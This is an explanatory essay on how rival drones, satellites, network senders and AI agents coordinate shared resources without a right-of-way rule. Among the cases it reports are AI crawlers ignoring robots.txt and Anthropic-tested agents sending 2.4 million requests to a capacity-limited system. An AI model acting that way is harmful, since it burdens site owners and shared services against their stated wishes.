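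The European Union adopted a different arrangement in 2021 for designated drone zones called U-space. Crewed aircraft not receiving air traffic control service must make themselves electronically visible in these zones, so the non-broadcasting aircraft in the American proposal should not be there. Before each flight, a drone operator must get authorisation from a traffic service. Police, medical, rescue and other special flights have priority, and the services handle all other requests in the order they arrive.

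### The trouble with first come, first served

First come, first served is a simple rule, and timestamps make it easy to check. It is probably the best rule while the sky is mostly empty, since a company that finds a block of airspace taken can fly a little higher or leave a minute later. It works less well at bottlenecks, such as the approach to a shopping centre from which several companies deliver.

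Suppose such an approach has room for 30 flights an hour. One company reserves 20 places in the morning in case orders come in, but uses only 12. A rival that delivers hot food can't plan until customers order. It needs 15 places and finds only 10 left. The rival cancels 5 flights while 8 reserved places go unused, even though all 27 flights would have fitted.

The first company has done nothing dishonest, and if reservations are free, its rival's best response is to book early too. Companies can also reserve more airspace than they need. A drone that needs a block 100 metres wide for two minutes, but reserves one 200 metres wide for four minutes, takes up four times what it needs. Drones do need some margin for wind and delays, so a regulator can't easily tell caution from hoarding.

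A charge for unused places would discourage speculative bookings. If a flight earns a company v and the company has a probability p of needing the place, a speculative booking is profitable only if pv exceeds (1 − p) times the charge. For a delivery that earns $4 and has a one-in-four chance of happening, a charge above $1.33 would make the booking unprofitable. The charge would also fall on companies whose customers cancel, and a large company could afford it more easily than a small one.

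Another option is to open reservations only a few minutes before take-off. This would suit hot food but not a hospital that sends blood samples on a fixed schedule, and it would favor whichever company's software sent its request fastest when booking opened. Busy airports use a third method, in which an airline must generally use at least 80% of a series of landing slots to keep it for the next season. Some airlines have flown nearly empty aircraft to meet that threshold. Drones are much cheaper to fly empty, so a similar rule could fill the approach with flights that deliver nothing.

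## Satellites that must avoid each other without a right-of-way rule

A satellite cannot wait for traffic to clear, as a drone company can by launching a minute later. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth every 96 minutes and crosses every other circular orbit at that height twice each time. Where two orbits cross at right angles, the satellites approach each other at more than 10 kilometres a second, too fast for the late turn a stand-on ship can make when the other ship fails to give way. Operators therefore have to agree hours or days ahead which satellite will move, and no binding rule specifies which one should.

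### From tracking to a probability

In 2021 the US Space Force's tracking squadron warned satellite operators of a close approach if it was due within 72 hours, the predicted distance was under one kilometre and the probability of a collision was above 1 in 10,000. This description comes from Goldman (2021), a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses communications satellites. Goldman was director of satellite policy at SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites.

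The probability depends on how large the satellites are, how near they should pass and how wrong that prediction may be. Suppose two rival companies have satellites on crossing orbits, and one is due to pass 300 metres above the other. They pass so quickly that the calculation can treat the encounter as a dart thrown at a flat target. If the errors are the same in both directions across the target, and large compared with the satellites, the probability is roughly

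P = R² / 2σ² × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

R is the sum of the two satellites' radii, d is the predicted distance between them, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in their relative position. With R = 5 metres, d = 300 metres and σ = 200 metres, the collision probability is 0.0003125 × 0.325, or about 1 in 9,900.

Better tracking would probably clear the alarm. If σ were 50 metres and the prediction still put the satellites 300 metres apart, the probability of a collision would be 1 in 13 billion. But worse tracking also lowers the probability. With σ at 1,000 metres it is 1 in 84,000, because the satellites' possible positions are spread over such a large area that they are unlikely to be in the same spot. A low probability can therefore mean either that the pass is safe or that the satellites' positions are poorly known.

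An operator can improve the prediction by sharing its satellite's *ephemeris*, a list of expected positions, along with an honest estimate of their error. Sharing this matters most for satellites that manoeuvre, because radar cannot detect a burn in advance.

### The threshold and the manoeuvre

The usual threshold for moving is a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, so both companies in the example would just decide to act. SpaceX now uses 3 in 10 million, along with some distance criteria, according to its half-yearly report to the FCC (SpaceX, 2026). With the same errors and satellite size, an operator using the usual threshold would move if the predicted miss were less than about 300 metres, and one using SpaceX's would move if it were less than about 750 metres.

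Between 300 and 750 metres, only the more cautious operator moves its satellite, so the difference in thresholds works like an unwritten right-of-way rule.

To avoid a close approach, a satellite typically fires its thrusters along its direction of travel about half an orbit beforehand, which changes its height at the crossing point. For a satellite at 550 kilometres, passing 500 metres higher takes a speed change of only 14 centimetres per second. Each burn uses little propellant, but a satellite may need dozens a year.

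### When both satellites move

Suppose the company with the upper satellite raises it by 500 metres, which would widen the gap from 300 metres to 800. The other company could lower its satellite, but thin air is already dragging it down, and it would soon have to use propellant to climb back. The company therefore combines avoidance with the climb and raises its satellite by 1,100 metres, intending to pass 800 metres above the other.

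| Upper satellite | Lower satellite | Gap at the crossing | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its orbit | Keeps its orbit | 300 metres | 1 in 9,900 |
| Rises 500 metres | Keeps its orbit | 800 metres | 1 in 9.5 million |
| Keeps its orbit | Rises 1,100 metres | 800 metres | 1 in 9.5 million |
| Rises 500 metres | Rises 1,100 metres | 300 metres | 1 in 9,900 |

As with the two cargo ships that both slowed down, either company could have solved the problem alone. Each checked its manoeuvre against the other satellite's old path and found it safe. Automation would not have helped, because a program that has only the old path will reach the same answer faster. The program needs the other satellite's future path, including any planned burn, early enough to recalculate.

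Exchanging plans isn't quite enough either, since both companies might respond by cancelling their burns. One company still has to keep to its plan while the other adapts. The four cases below differ mainly in whether and how the operators decided which one would adapt.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, American tracking data showed a possible close approach on 2 September between Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), and one of the first 60 Starlinks. According to ESA (2019), its team contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act. The probability of a collision first passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent Aeolus the commands to move. On Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted close approach, Aeolus fired its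 thrusters three times to rise by 350 metres.

Seradata's *ESA moves its Aeolus spacecraft in "game of chicken"* (2019) reports that SpaceX blamed an email fault inside the company. According to Gizmodo Australia, SpaceX said that it never received the alert it expected.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. When SpaceX declined to move, the collision probability was still below ESA's own threshold, so this was hardly a refusal to avoid a crash. ESA also knew that the other satellite would stay where it was, so this wasn't much of a game of chicken. ESA said the early contact let it act without risk of conflict, and its head of space safety, Holger Krag, found no one at fault.

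But the arrangement was fragile, because ESA was relying on an answer SpaceX had given when the risk looked much smaller. If someone at SpaceX had seen the later figures on Sunday night and moved the Starlink without telling ESA, both satellites could have moved. An operator that promises not to move its satellite needs to say when the promise expires, or be required to announce any change of plan.

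### OneWeb and Starlink

In April 2021, a SpaceX Starlink satellite passed close to a satellite owned by OneWeb, a rival internet company. AIAA, an aerospace engineers' institute, summarised the first press reports in *SpaceX, OneWeb Satellites Come Within 190 Feet of Each Other in Orbit* (2021), which gives the distance as 58 metres. OneWeb's government affairs chief, Chris McLaughlin, told The Verge that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer out of the way.

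Goldman's filing gives SpaceX's version, with times:

- On 1 April OneWeb emailed about an alert, and SpaceX replied within minutes that its satellite could manoeuvre.
- On 2 April, in a first call, SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually. Both companies agreed to wait for the next tracking data.
- In a second call that day, SpaceX advised waiting longer. OneWeb needed more time to plan a manoeuvre than SpaceX did, so it chose to move, and asked SpaceX to turn off the Starlink's automatic avoidance. SpaceX did so.
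- On 3 April OneWeb's satellite manoeuvred. The Space Force measured the distance at the pass as 1,120 metres, and the tracking company LeoLabs as 1,072.

The companies agree that SpaceX switched off its automatic avoidance system but disagree about what doing so meant. Goldman quotes McLaughlin as telling the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX "couldn't do anything to avoid a collision". But an operator turns off automatic avoidance to make its satellite stand on, or hold its course. With the system running, the Starlink satellite might have responded to OneWeb's manoeuvre with one of its own.

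OneWeb and SpaceX also disagree about how dangerous the close approach was. Trackers measured a distance of more than a kilometre between the satellites, but only after OneWeb had moved its own, so the measurement doesn't settle the question. SpaceX has better evidence in a Space Force message that put the probability of a collision below the usual threshold. The message arrived after OneWeb had planned its manoeuvre but before it carried it out. OneWeb may therefore have moved its satellite unnecessarily, but because its planning process was slower, it had to decide before it could have known that.

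SpaceX then stated that OneWeb had offered, in a meeting with the FCC, to retract its remarks. OneWeb denied this in a filing quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*. Both companies had a commercial interest in how the event was described, because OneWeb was asking the FCC to put conditions on SpaceX's licence. The head of the Space Force squadron's spaceflight safety wing, who had no such interest, called the event a good example of responsible operation.

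According to the filing, OneWeb acknowledged that its shared error estimates were too small, a known fault, and SpaceX therefore gave less weight to calculations based on them. In the worked example, an error estimate of 50 metres instead of 200 would lower the calculated collision probability from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 13 billion, and neither company would move its satellite.

### The Chinese space station

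In December 2021 China sent the UN Secretary-General a diplomatic note about two Starlink satellites that had come close to its space station, which had a crew of three each time. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes the note and the American reply.

According to China, Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 kilometres to 382 by late June, and the Chinese space station had to move out of its way on 1 July. The station moved again on 21 October to avoid Starlink-2305. That satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown", so China could not assess the error in its predicted orbit.

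The United States replied in January 2022 that its Space Command had found no significant probability of a collision in either case, and so had no reason to send an emergency warning. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to make contact before the note. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the authorities had emailed the American side several times and received no answer. Nobody has published the emails, so it is impossible to tell which account is right, or whether the messages went to an address that no one was checking.

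The astronomer Jonathan McDowell used public orbital data to confirm both approaches and both of the station's manoeuvres. He put the October pass at under one kilometre if the station had not manoeuvred, although SpaceNews had earlier reported his figure as within three kilometres.

A pass at one kilometre can alarm one side but not the other because they use different tests. NASA considers moving the International Space Station if an object is due to enter a box around it that is 50 kilometres long, 50 wide and 4 deep. A pass at one kilometre is well inside that box, yet the calculated probability of collision can be tiny. For a station and a satellite with a combined radius of 30 metres and a position uncertainty of 200 metres, it is 1 in 24 million. China was in effect objecting to the 200-metre figure, because nobody outside the company can estimate the uncertainty reliably when a satellite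 is thrusting all the time and its operator hasn't shared the plan.

On 1 July the station moved about three and a half hours before the predicted pass. McDowell found that the Starlink seemed to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time, apparently with no communication between the operators. The two burns happened to be compatible. In October the station moved nearly 19 hours ahead, and McDowell found no avoidance burn by the Starlink. Its automatic system may not have failed, since Goldman's filing says that Starlinks normally manoeuvred about 12 hours before a conjunction, and by then the station had already moved.

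SpaceX shared some information about the Chinese station with the US State Department. "I don't know what happens after," SpaceX vice president Bill Gerstenmaier said at a conference that November. Every message had to pass through two governments before reaching an operator who might need it within hours.

In February 2022, China began publishing its space station's orbit every day. SpaceX's memo *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* shows that Starlink satellites still have to pass through the station's altitude on their way up and down, and describes how the company plans their paths to stay clear of the station.

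### Starlink-6079 and the Kinetica 1 launch

On 12 December 2025 Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, wrote that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometres. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit. The rocket, a Kinetica 1 built by CAS Space, had released nine satellites. SpaceX's report to the FCC dates the launch to 10 December. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (Wall, 2025) and other American coverage give 9 December, probably because it was still the previous evening in the United States.

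CAS Space replied that it always chooses launch times that avoid known objects, as it is required to do. If the close pass did occur, it came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated from the rocket. By then the launch company's job was over, and coordination was up to the satellites' operators. Emposat, the Chinese company that provided tracking and control for nearly all of the nine, questioned the 200-metre figure. Its vice president, Cao Meng, told Ma that American tracking of Chinese objects depends on outside observation and may be inaccurate (*Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*).

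Both companies could be telling the truth. The launch check covers the rocket's flight and a short time afterwards. The Space Force then needs between a day and several weeks to identify the new objects and start checking them for close approaches. Until then, a satellite can be in a busy orbit with no one checking its path, even if every company has followed the rules.

SpaceX's report calls this the launch collision avoidance gap. SpaceX says it deals with the gap for its own satellites by releasing them at around 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, arranging temporary catalogue numbers beforehand, and uploading their predicted paths within hours. The report also lists three close approaches in which a Starlink could not reduce the risk as intended because predictions for satellites from this Kinetica 1 launch were missing or late. Two similar failures followed launches of the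 American-built Electron, so the problem is not limited to Chinese launches.

### Moving for everybody

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) calculates that they made more than 355,000 in the year to May 2026, over three times the figure for 2024. The satellites' software decides and acts without waiting for a person. Ten satellites belonging to other operators caused 13,541, or 6.5%, of the 207,152 manoeuvres.

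The system rarely fails. SpaceX's report lists 22 occasions in the half-year when a Starlink did not reduce the risk as far as intended:

| Cause | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Poor tracking of debris and other objects | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| An outage of Space-Track, the US website that distributes the warnings | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellites with a missing or inaccurate ephemeris | 2 |

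None of the 22 led to a collision, but small risks add up. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink will have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If so, the chance of at least one collision by then would be 63%. One in a million seems too high for recent manoeuvres, because SpaceX now moves a satellite when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million, and the risk left afterwards should be lower than that. At 3 in 10 million per manoeuvre, the chance of a collision would be 26%. But SpaceX used a looser threshold in earlier years, and the passes it ignores also carry some risk.

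Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts the collision probabilities because nobody can predict how changes in space weather will affect drag. He thinks satellites often waste fuel "dodging ghosts". He also points out that doubling the number of satellites in one region roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might meet.

Apart from cases covered by agreements, other operators moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in the half-year. Starlink acts like the agent in the crossing game that always yields, which gives everyone else a reason to hold course. SpaceX can sustain this, and with the largest fleet it has the most to lose from debris.

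The policy also solves the coordination problem, but only while just one fleet follows it. Amazon and the Chinese Qianfan project are now launching large constellations. If their software also moves their satellites out of everyone's way, two satellites from different fleets that approach each other will both climb, as in the last row of the table above.

### Who shares their plans

In October 2026 SpaceX reported about 164,000 close approaches in six months that happened within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Its Starlinks had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year, and only about half of the operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). SpaceX was campaigning for more sharing and did not define a close approach in that report, so the 164,000 figure shouldn't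 be read as a count of near misses.

In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass a safe 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes the company's tracking system of the same name, reports that the system detected the change and that the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. The system uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, small cameras that Starlink satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. Together, the cameras also detect passing satellites about 30 million times a day.

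SpaceX opened the service to outside operators free of charge on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Operators that submit their planned paths get warnings based on Stargaze data in return. This exchange gives them a selfish reason to share, but it also makes them depend on their largest competitor for safety information.

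The public alternative is the US government's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). By October 2026 it had 87 pilot organisations with over 11,380 satellites. SpaceX is a pilot user and runs more than 11,000 Starlinks, so it probably owns most of those satellites. Twelve other governments also had accounts, but China and Russia did not (Office of Space Commerce, *Traffic Coordination System for Space*, 2026). Registered users can look up other operators' contact details and have a planned manoeuvre screened beforehand, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation* (2026).

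Screening a planned path would catch many mistakes, but screening alone doesn't stop two operators from moving at once. If the two companies in the example submit new paths at the same moment, and the system checks each against the other's old path, both will pass even if the new paths conflict. The drone directory avoids this by rejecting whichever plan arrives second. A satellite service could do the same if operators agreed to wait for its approval.

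Many operators can't reach each other yet. One told a workshop in September 2025 that it had found 1,600 satellites in the region where it operates and had no contact details for about half of them. To arrange how to coordinate manoeuvres, it emailed the roughly 60 operators it could identify, and 8 replied. AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop Key Findings* (2026) records this account and some progress with China. Chinese commercial operators had shown interest in direct contact, and some individuals were already coordinating, though this took too much labour to work for large constellations.

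Sharing does not stop an operator that wants to come close. On 17 October 2026, the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, an American-registered radar satellite with ties to Ukraine's war effort, without the consent of ICEYE-X36's operator. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that the distance may have been a few hundred metres. This was not a coordination failure, and a right-of-way rule would not have prevented it, because the Russian satellite could have followed if ICEYE-X36 had moved away.

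### Four rules for who should move

Several proposals set out who should move when operators do want to avoid each other. They give different answers in the running example once the two satellites are described in more detail. Suppose the upper one is a six-year-old imaging satellite in its working orbit, with strong thrusters but little fuel. Its team needs a day to plan a manoeuvre. The lower one is a month-old internet satellite that is still climbing to a higher orbit, with weak electric thrusters, plenty of propellant and automatic avoidance.

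| Who should move | Result in the example | What both companies must know |
|---|---|---|
| The more manoeuvrable satellite | Unclear | Thrust, fuel and reaction time |
| The newcomer | The internet satellite | Launch dates |
| The less burdened satellite | Probably the internet satellite | What a manoeuvre costs each owner |
| Whoever agreed to beforehand | Depends on the agreement | The agreement |

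*The more manoeuvrable satellite* could be the one required to move. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, bases the right-of-way rules in its voluntary best practices largely on this idea. This rule works well when one satellite has no thrusters. Here the imaging satellite can move faster once it starts, but the internet satellite can decide sooner and loses less by moving. A usable rule has to rank these qualities or sort satellites into a few classes, with a tie-break for two in the same class. Dickey's worry about understated abilities applies here too.

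A rule could require the newer satellite to move. Launch dates are public, and the American catalogue numbers objects roughly in order, so catalogue numbers could break ties. But the rule would favour whoever filled an orbit first, and a company that replaced an old satellite would lose its priority unless the replacement inherited it. The rule would also have failed after the Kinetica 1 launch, because the new satellites weren't in the catalogue yet and their operators had not shared their paths.

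*The less burdened satellite moves.* This rule would probably protect the imaging satellite, which has less fuel to spare. The internet satellite's operator might reply that its satellite had already moved 40 times that year and that it was somebody else's turn. Neither company can check the other's burden, and the one that exaggerates more will move less. Making the lighter satellite move, as in the simulation study mentioned at the beginning, would reduce this problem, because mass is harder to misstate than burden.

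Some operators agree beforehand which satellite will move. Under an agreement that NASA and SpaceX signed in March 2021, Starlinks move and NASA's satellites keep to their planned paths. SpaceX's report describes an arrangement for satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, in which the passing satellite is responsible for moving early on and the Starlink takes over shortly before the closest approach if any risk remains. This resembles Rule 17 of the COLREGs, but without the period when both ships may act. If the passing satellite's operator fails to remove the risk, SpaceX still has time to move the Starlink, and neither has to telephone the other.

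The two companies in the example could not copy that arrangement directly. The imaging satellite is the resident, so it would have the late role, but its team needs a day. They would do better to let the imaging satellite move only if its owner announces a plan more than a day ahead, and otherwise leave all avoidance to the internet satellite. An agreement can include details like this, which a general rule would miss. But each pair of operators would need its own agreement, and 60 operators form 1,770 pairs.

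International rules do less to settle the matter. The UN's 2019 guidelines for the long-term sustainability of outer space encourage operators to check for conjunctions and exchange contact details, but they are voluntary and don't assign roles. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would require operators, including foreign companies that sell services in the EU, to use a collision-avoidance service. Both companies in the example would then get the warning, but they would still need a rule for how to respond.

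The most promising approach would be a default rule that depends only on public facts, such as the newcomer rule, and that any two operators could replace with their own agreement. An operator whose email went unanswered would then still know what the other side was supposed to do. The default matters most for operators that don't talk to each other, and American and Chinese companies would both have to accept it.

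Hugh Lewis would rather keep the constellations at different altitudes so that they seldom meet. SpaceX has taken a step in that direction. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils Stargaze space tracking system* (2026) reports that, after several near misses, the company decided to lower some 4,400 Starlinks to about 480 kilometres, where there is less traffic. But Lewis concedes that separation favours whoever arrives first, because nobody else can then use that altitude. Satellites bound for higher orbits would still have to climb through it.

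## Software agents acting for rival users and firms

Software agents don't collide physically, but they use the same calendars, servers, files and markets, so they can still get in each other's way. Their encounters go wrong in several ways:

- Two assistants claim the same dentist's appointment for different patients.
- Thousands of agents send requests to one server faster than it can answer.
- Two agents edit the same file, and the one that saves last wipes out the other's changes.
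- Two agents each hold something the other needs, and they deadlock like the four robots at the junction.

Most of these clashes do far less harm than a collision at sea, and the agents can often try again. So some rules that would be too dangerous for ships work well for software.

### Waiting a random time

Early Ethernet networks joined many computers to one cable, with no computer in charge. If two transmitted at once, their signals garbled each other. Each sender then waited a random number of short time slots before trying again, a method called *random back-off*. It picked 0 or 1 after the first clash, a number from 0 to 3 after the second, from 0 to 7 after the third, and so on.

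Two senders pick the same number with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so the chance that all three retries fail is 1 in 64. When more computers compete, they clash more often and so pick from a wider range of numbers, without anyone having to count the computers. Each clash wastes only a fraction of a millisecond.

A sender that always picks 0 will always beat one that follows the rule. The sender following the rule either picks a higher number and waits, or also picks 0, in which case they clash and its next range is even wider. But two senders that always pick 0 never get through, so refusing to yield works only against someone who yields, as in the crossing game.

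### Slow increase, sharp cut

Back-off determines who goes first, but the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, also has to limit how fast each sender transmits. In October 1986, senders that kept retransmitting lost data helped to congest a link between two sites in Berkeley, California, and its speed fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Under a remedy that the engineer Van Jacobson published in 1988, each sender increases the amount of data it has in transit by one packet per round trip, and halves that amount when a packet is lost, which it treats as a sign of congestion.

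Suppose two programs owned by rival companies share a link that can hold 100 packets. One starts with 70 in transit and the other with 10. For simplicity, both have the same round-trip time and detect a loss as soon as the link is full.

| Stage | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Link full after 10 round trips | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
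| Link full after 25 more | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link full after 25 more | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| Link full after 25 more | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

When two senders each add one packet, the gap between their shares stays the same. When both halve their shares, the gap halves too, so the shares converge without the senders communicating. If both instead cut by a fixed number of packets, a gap of 60 packets would stay at 60.

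If one sender stops cutting back once both have reached 50 packets, only the other halves its share each time the link fills. That sender recovers to just three quarters of its previous share before the link fills again, so it falls to 37.5 packets, then 28.1, and fewer than 3 after ten rounds. The sender that stopped cutting back ends up with nearly the whole link. If both stopped, the congestion of 1986 would return.

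A company can also gain without breaking the rule. A program that opens four connections gets about four fifths of the link when its rival opens one, because TCP divides capacity among connections rather than owners. Any convention that treats agents equally has this weakness if one company can run as many agents as it likes.

TCP has survived partly because it comes with the operating system, so few companies write their own version. Google wrote one, called BBR, which uses a different method to decide how fast to send data. Ware and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2019 that a single BBR connection could take 40% of a link it shared with 16 ordinary ones, when an equal share would have been about 6%. Google has since revised BBR, but the finding shows how a company can upset a convention while trying to improve its own service.

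### A request that programs can ignore

Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should stay out of. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made it a formal standard in 2022 and warned that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization".

A crawler that ignores robots.txt still gets the pages, and the site's owner pays for the extra traffic. A crawler also gains nothing when other crawlers obey the file, so robots.txt barely counts as a convention in Lewis's sense. Compliance depends on goodwill, reputation and the threat of being blocked.

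In a study published in 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tested compliance by varying the robots.txt instructions on their institution's websites and following 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures are consistent with the Duke results.

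There is also a dispute about which programs robots.txt applies to. Google says its tools for fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. The operator of an AI assistant that opens forty pages to answer one question could claim the same exemption, although the requests reaching the server would look much like a crawler's.

### What agent protocols standardise

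Two protocols for AI agents are now in wide use. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. Bădică and colleagues call it a clean and standard way for agents to reach tools, such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents find each other and hand over work.

| Matter to settle | What A2A provides |
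|---|---|
| Identity | An "agent card" that names the agent and its provider, which the provider can sign |
| Discovery | A list of the agent's skills, on the card |
| Task messages | A standard way to send a task and report that it is in progress, needs input, or has finished or failed |
| Priority | No general rule |

Suppose two patients' assistants both ask a dentist's booking agent for three o'clock on Friday. A2A lets the booking agent read both requests and report back on each, but it doesn't determine who gets the appointment. The dentist's own software decides that, probably in favour of whichever request arrived first. This works when one party owns the thing in dispute, but not when two agents have equal rights to a shared file. The proposed protocol MPAC is meant to handle such cases.

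The web has had a partial remedy for overwritten data since the 1990s. A program that reads a document can also get a tag identifying the current version, then send the tag back when it saves changes. The server rejects the changes if someone else has altered the document in the meantime. The drone companies' shared directory uses the same idea. This method works only if the server requires the tag, and it can't detect contradictory edits to different documents.

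When a protocol doesn't cover a situation, agents can write to each other in ordinary language, which can express almost any proposal. But Bădică and colleagues warn that natural language is prone to ambiguity, which older, formal agent languages were designed to avoid. For example, "I'll take the afternoon" might be a reservation, a preference or an offer to leave the morning free.

### When every agent has the same idea

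Random back-off works because the senders make different choices, but copies of one language model often make the same choice. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to advance its own jobs, but together they caused the kind of congestion that TCP's rule prevents. A server can guard against this by limiting each owner's requests, provided it can identify each agent's owner.

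*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests for deadlock with a classic puzzle. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. In the experiment, five copies of a language model each chose at every step whether to take a fork, put down what they held or wait. They acted simultaneously and could not communicate.

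Deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that picked legal actions at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, but with 20 to 30 runs per model, that rate is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.2's.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst:

| Change | Runs with deadlock |
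|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a random time before taking a fork | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |

One round of messages lets every agent announce a plan but leaves no time to revise plans that clash. The skippers in the Dutch simulator study had a similar problem when each broadcast a route and waited for the other to adapt. Three rounds gave the agents time to settle on different roles, even though they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. The numbering rule, a tie-break like the comparison of aircraft addresses in TCAS, worked just as well without any messages.

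Increasing the group from five agents to ten also cut deadlock, from 90% of runs to 10%, but this may not mean that larger groups coordinate better. A run counts as deadlocked if at any moment every fork is taken and no agent has two, which is less likely to happen by chance with ten forks than with five. The measure also counts brief jams that the agents might have cleared a step later by putting a fork down. All the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so the experiment tests miscoordination but not rivalry.

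### How language models arrive at a convention

Agents may develop a convention through repeated encounters even without a written rule, as the telephone users of Oberlin did. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with 24 copies of a language model. In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

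With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Chance alone did not decide the winning name. With a choice of only Q or M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no preference. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, because the model responded differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letter. Repetition then magnified the difference. A company that tested one agent alone would find no bias, but a market of such agents could reliably favour one option.

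Barrie and Törnberg questioned whether this is a social process, objecting that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that every model they asked described the game as one against a single opponent, not one played in a population. The strategy the models described was to stick with the first name that worked. If the agents had followed it, different pairs would have got stuck on different names.

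Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reran the game with twelve open models. When every agent saw the names in the same order, the group seemed to agree without negotiating because its members already favoured the same name. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so this finding doesn't invalidate their result, but it does show that some apparent coordination can be a shared habit.

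The more important limit for agents with rival owners is that every group consisted of copies of one model. Two companies may use models with different habits, which could slow agreement or prevent it. The pair of GPT-3.5 models trained on opposite emergency-vehicle rules shows what can go wrong if such agents have to act before they have had time to learn from each other.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

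Once a group had agreed on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different one. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. The 2% figure was one agent in a population of 48.

Short memories help explain how a minority can succeed. If 10% of agents are committed to the new name, fewer than 1% of the others will have met committed agents in at least three of their last five encounters. If 25% are committed, that share rises to about 10%. The agents who have had these encounters have good reason to think the convention has changed, and if they switch, they help persuade the rest.

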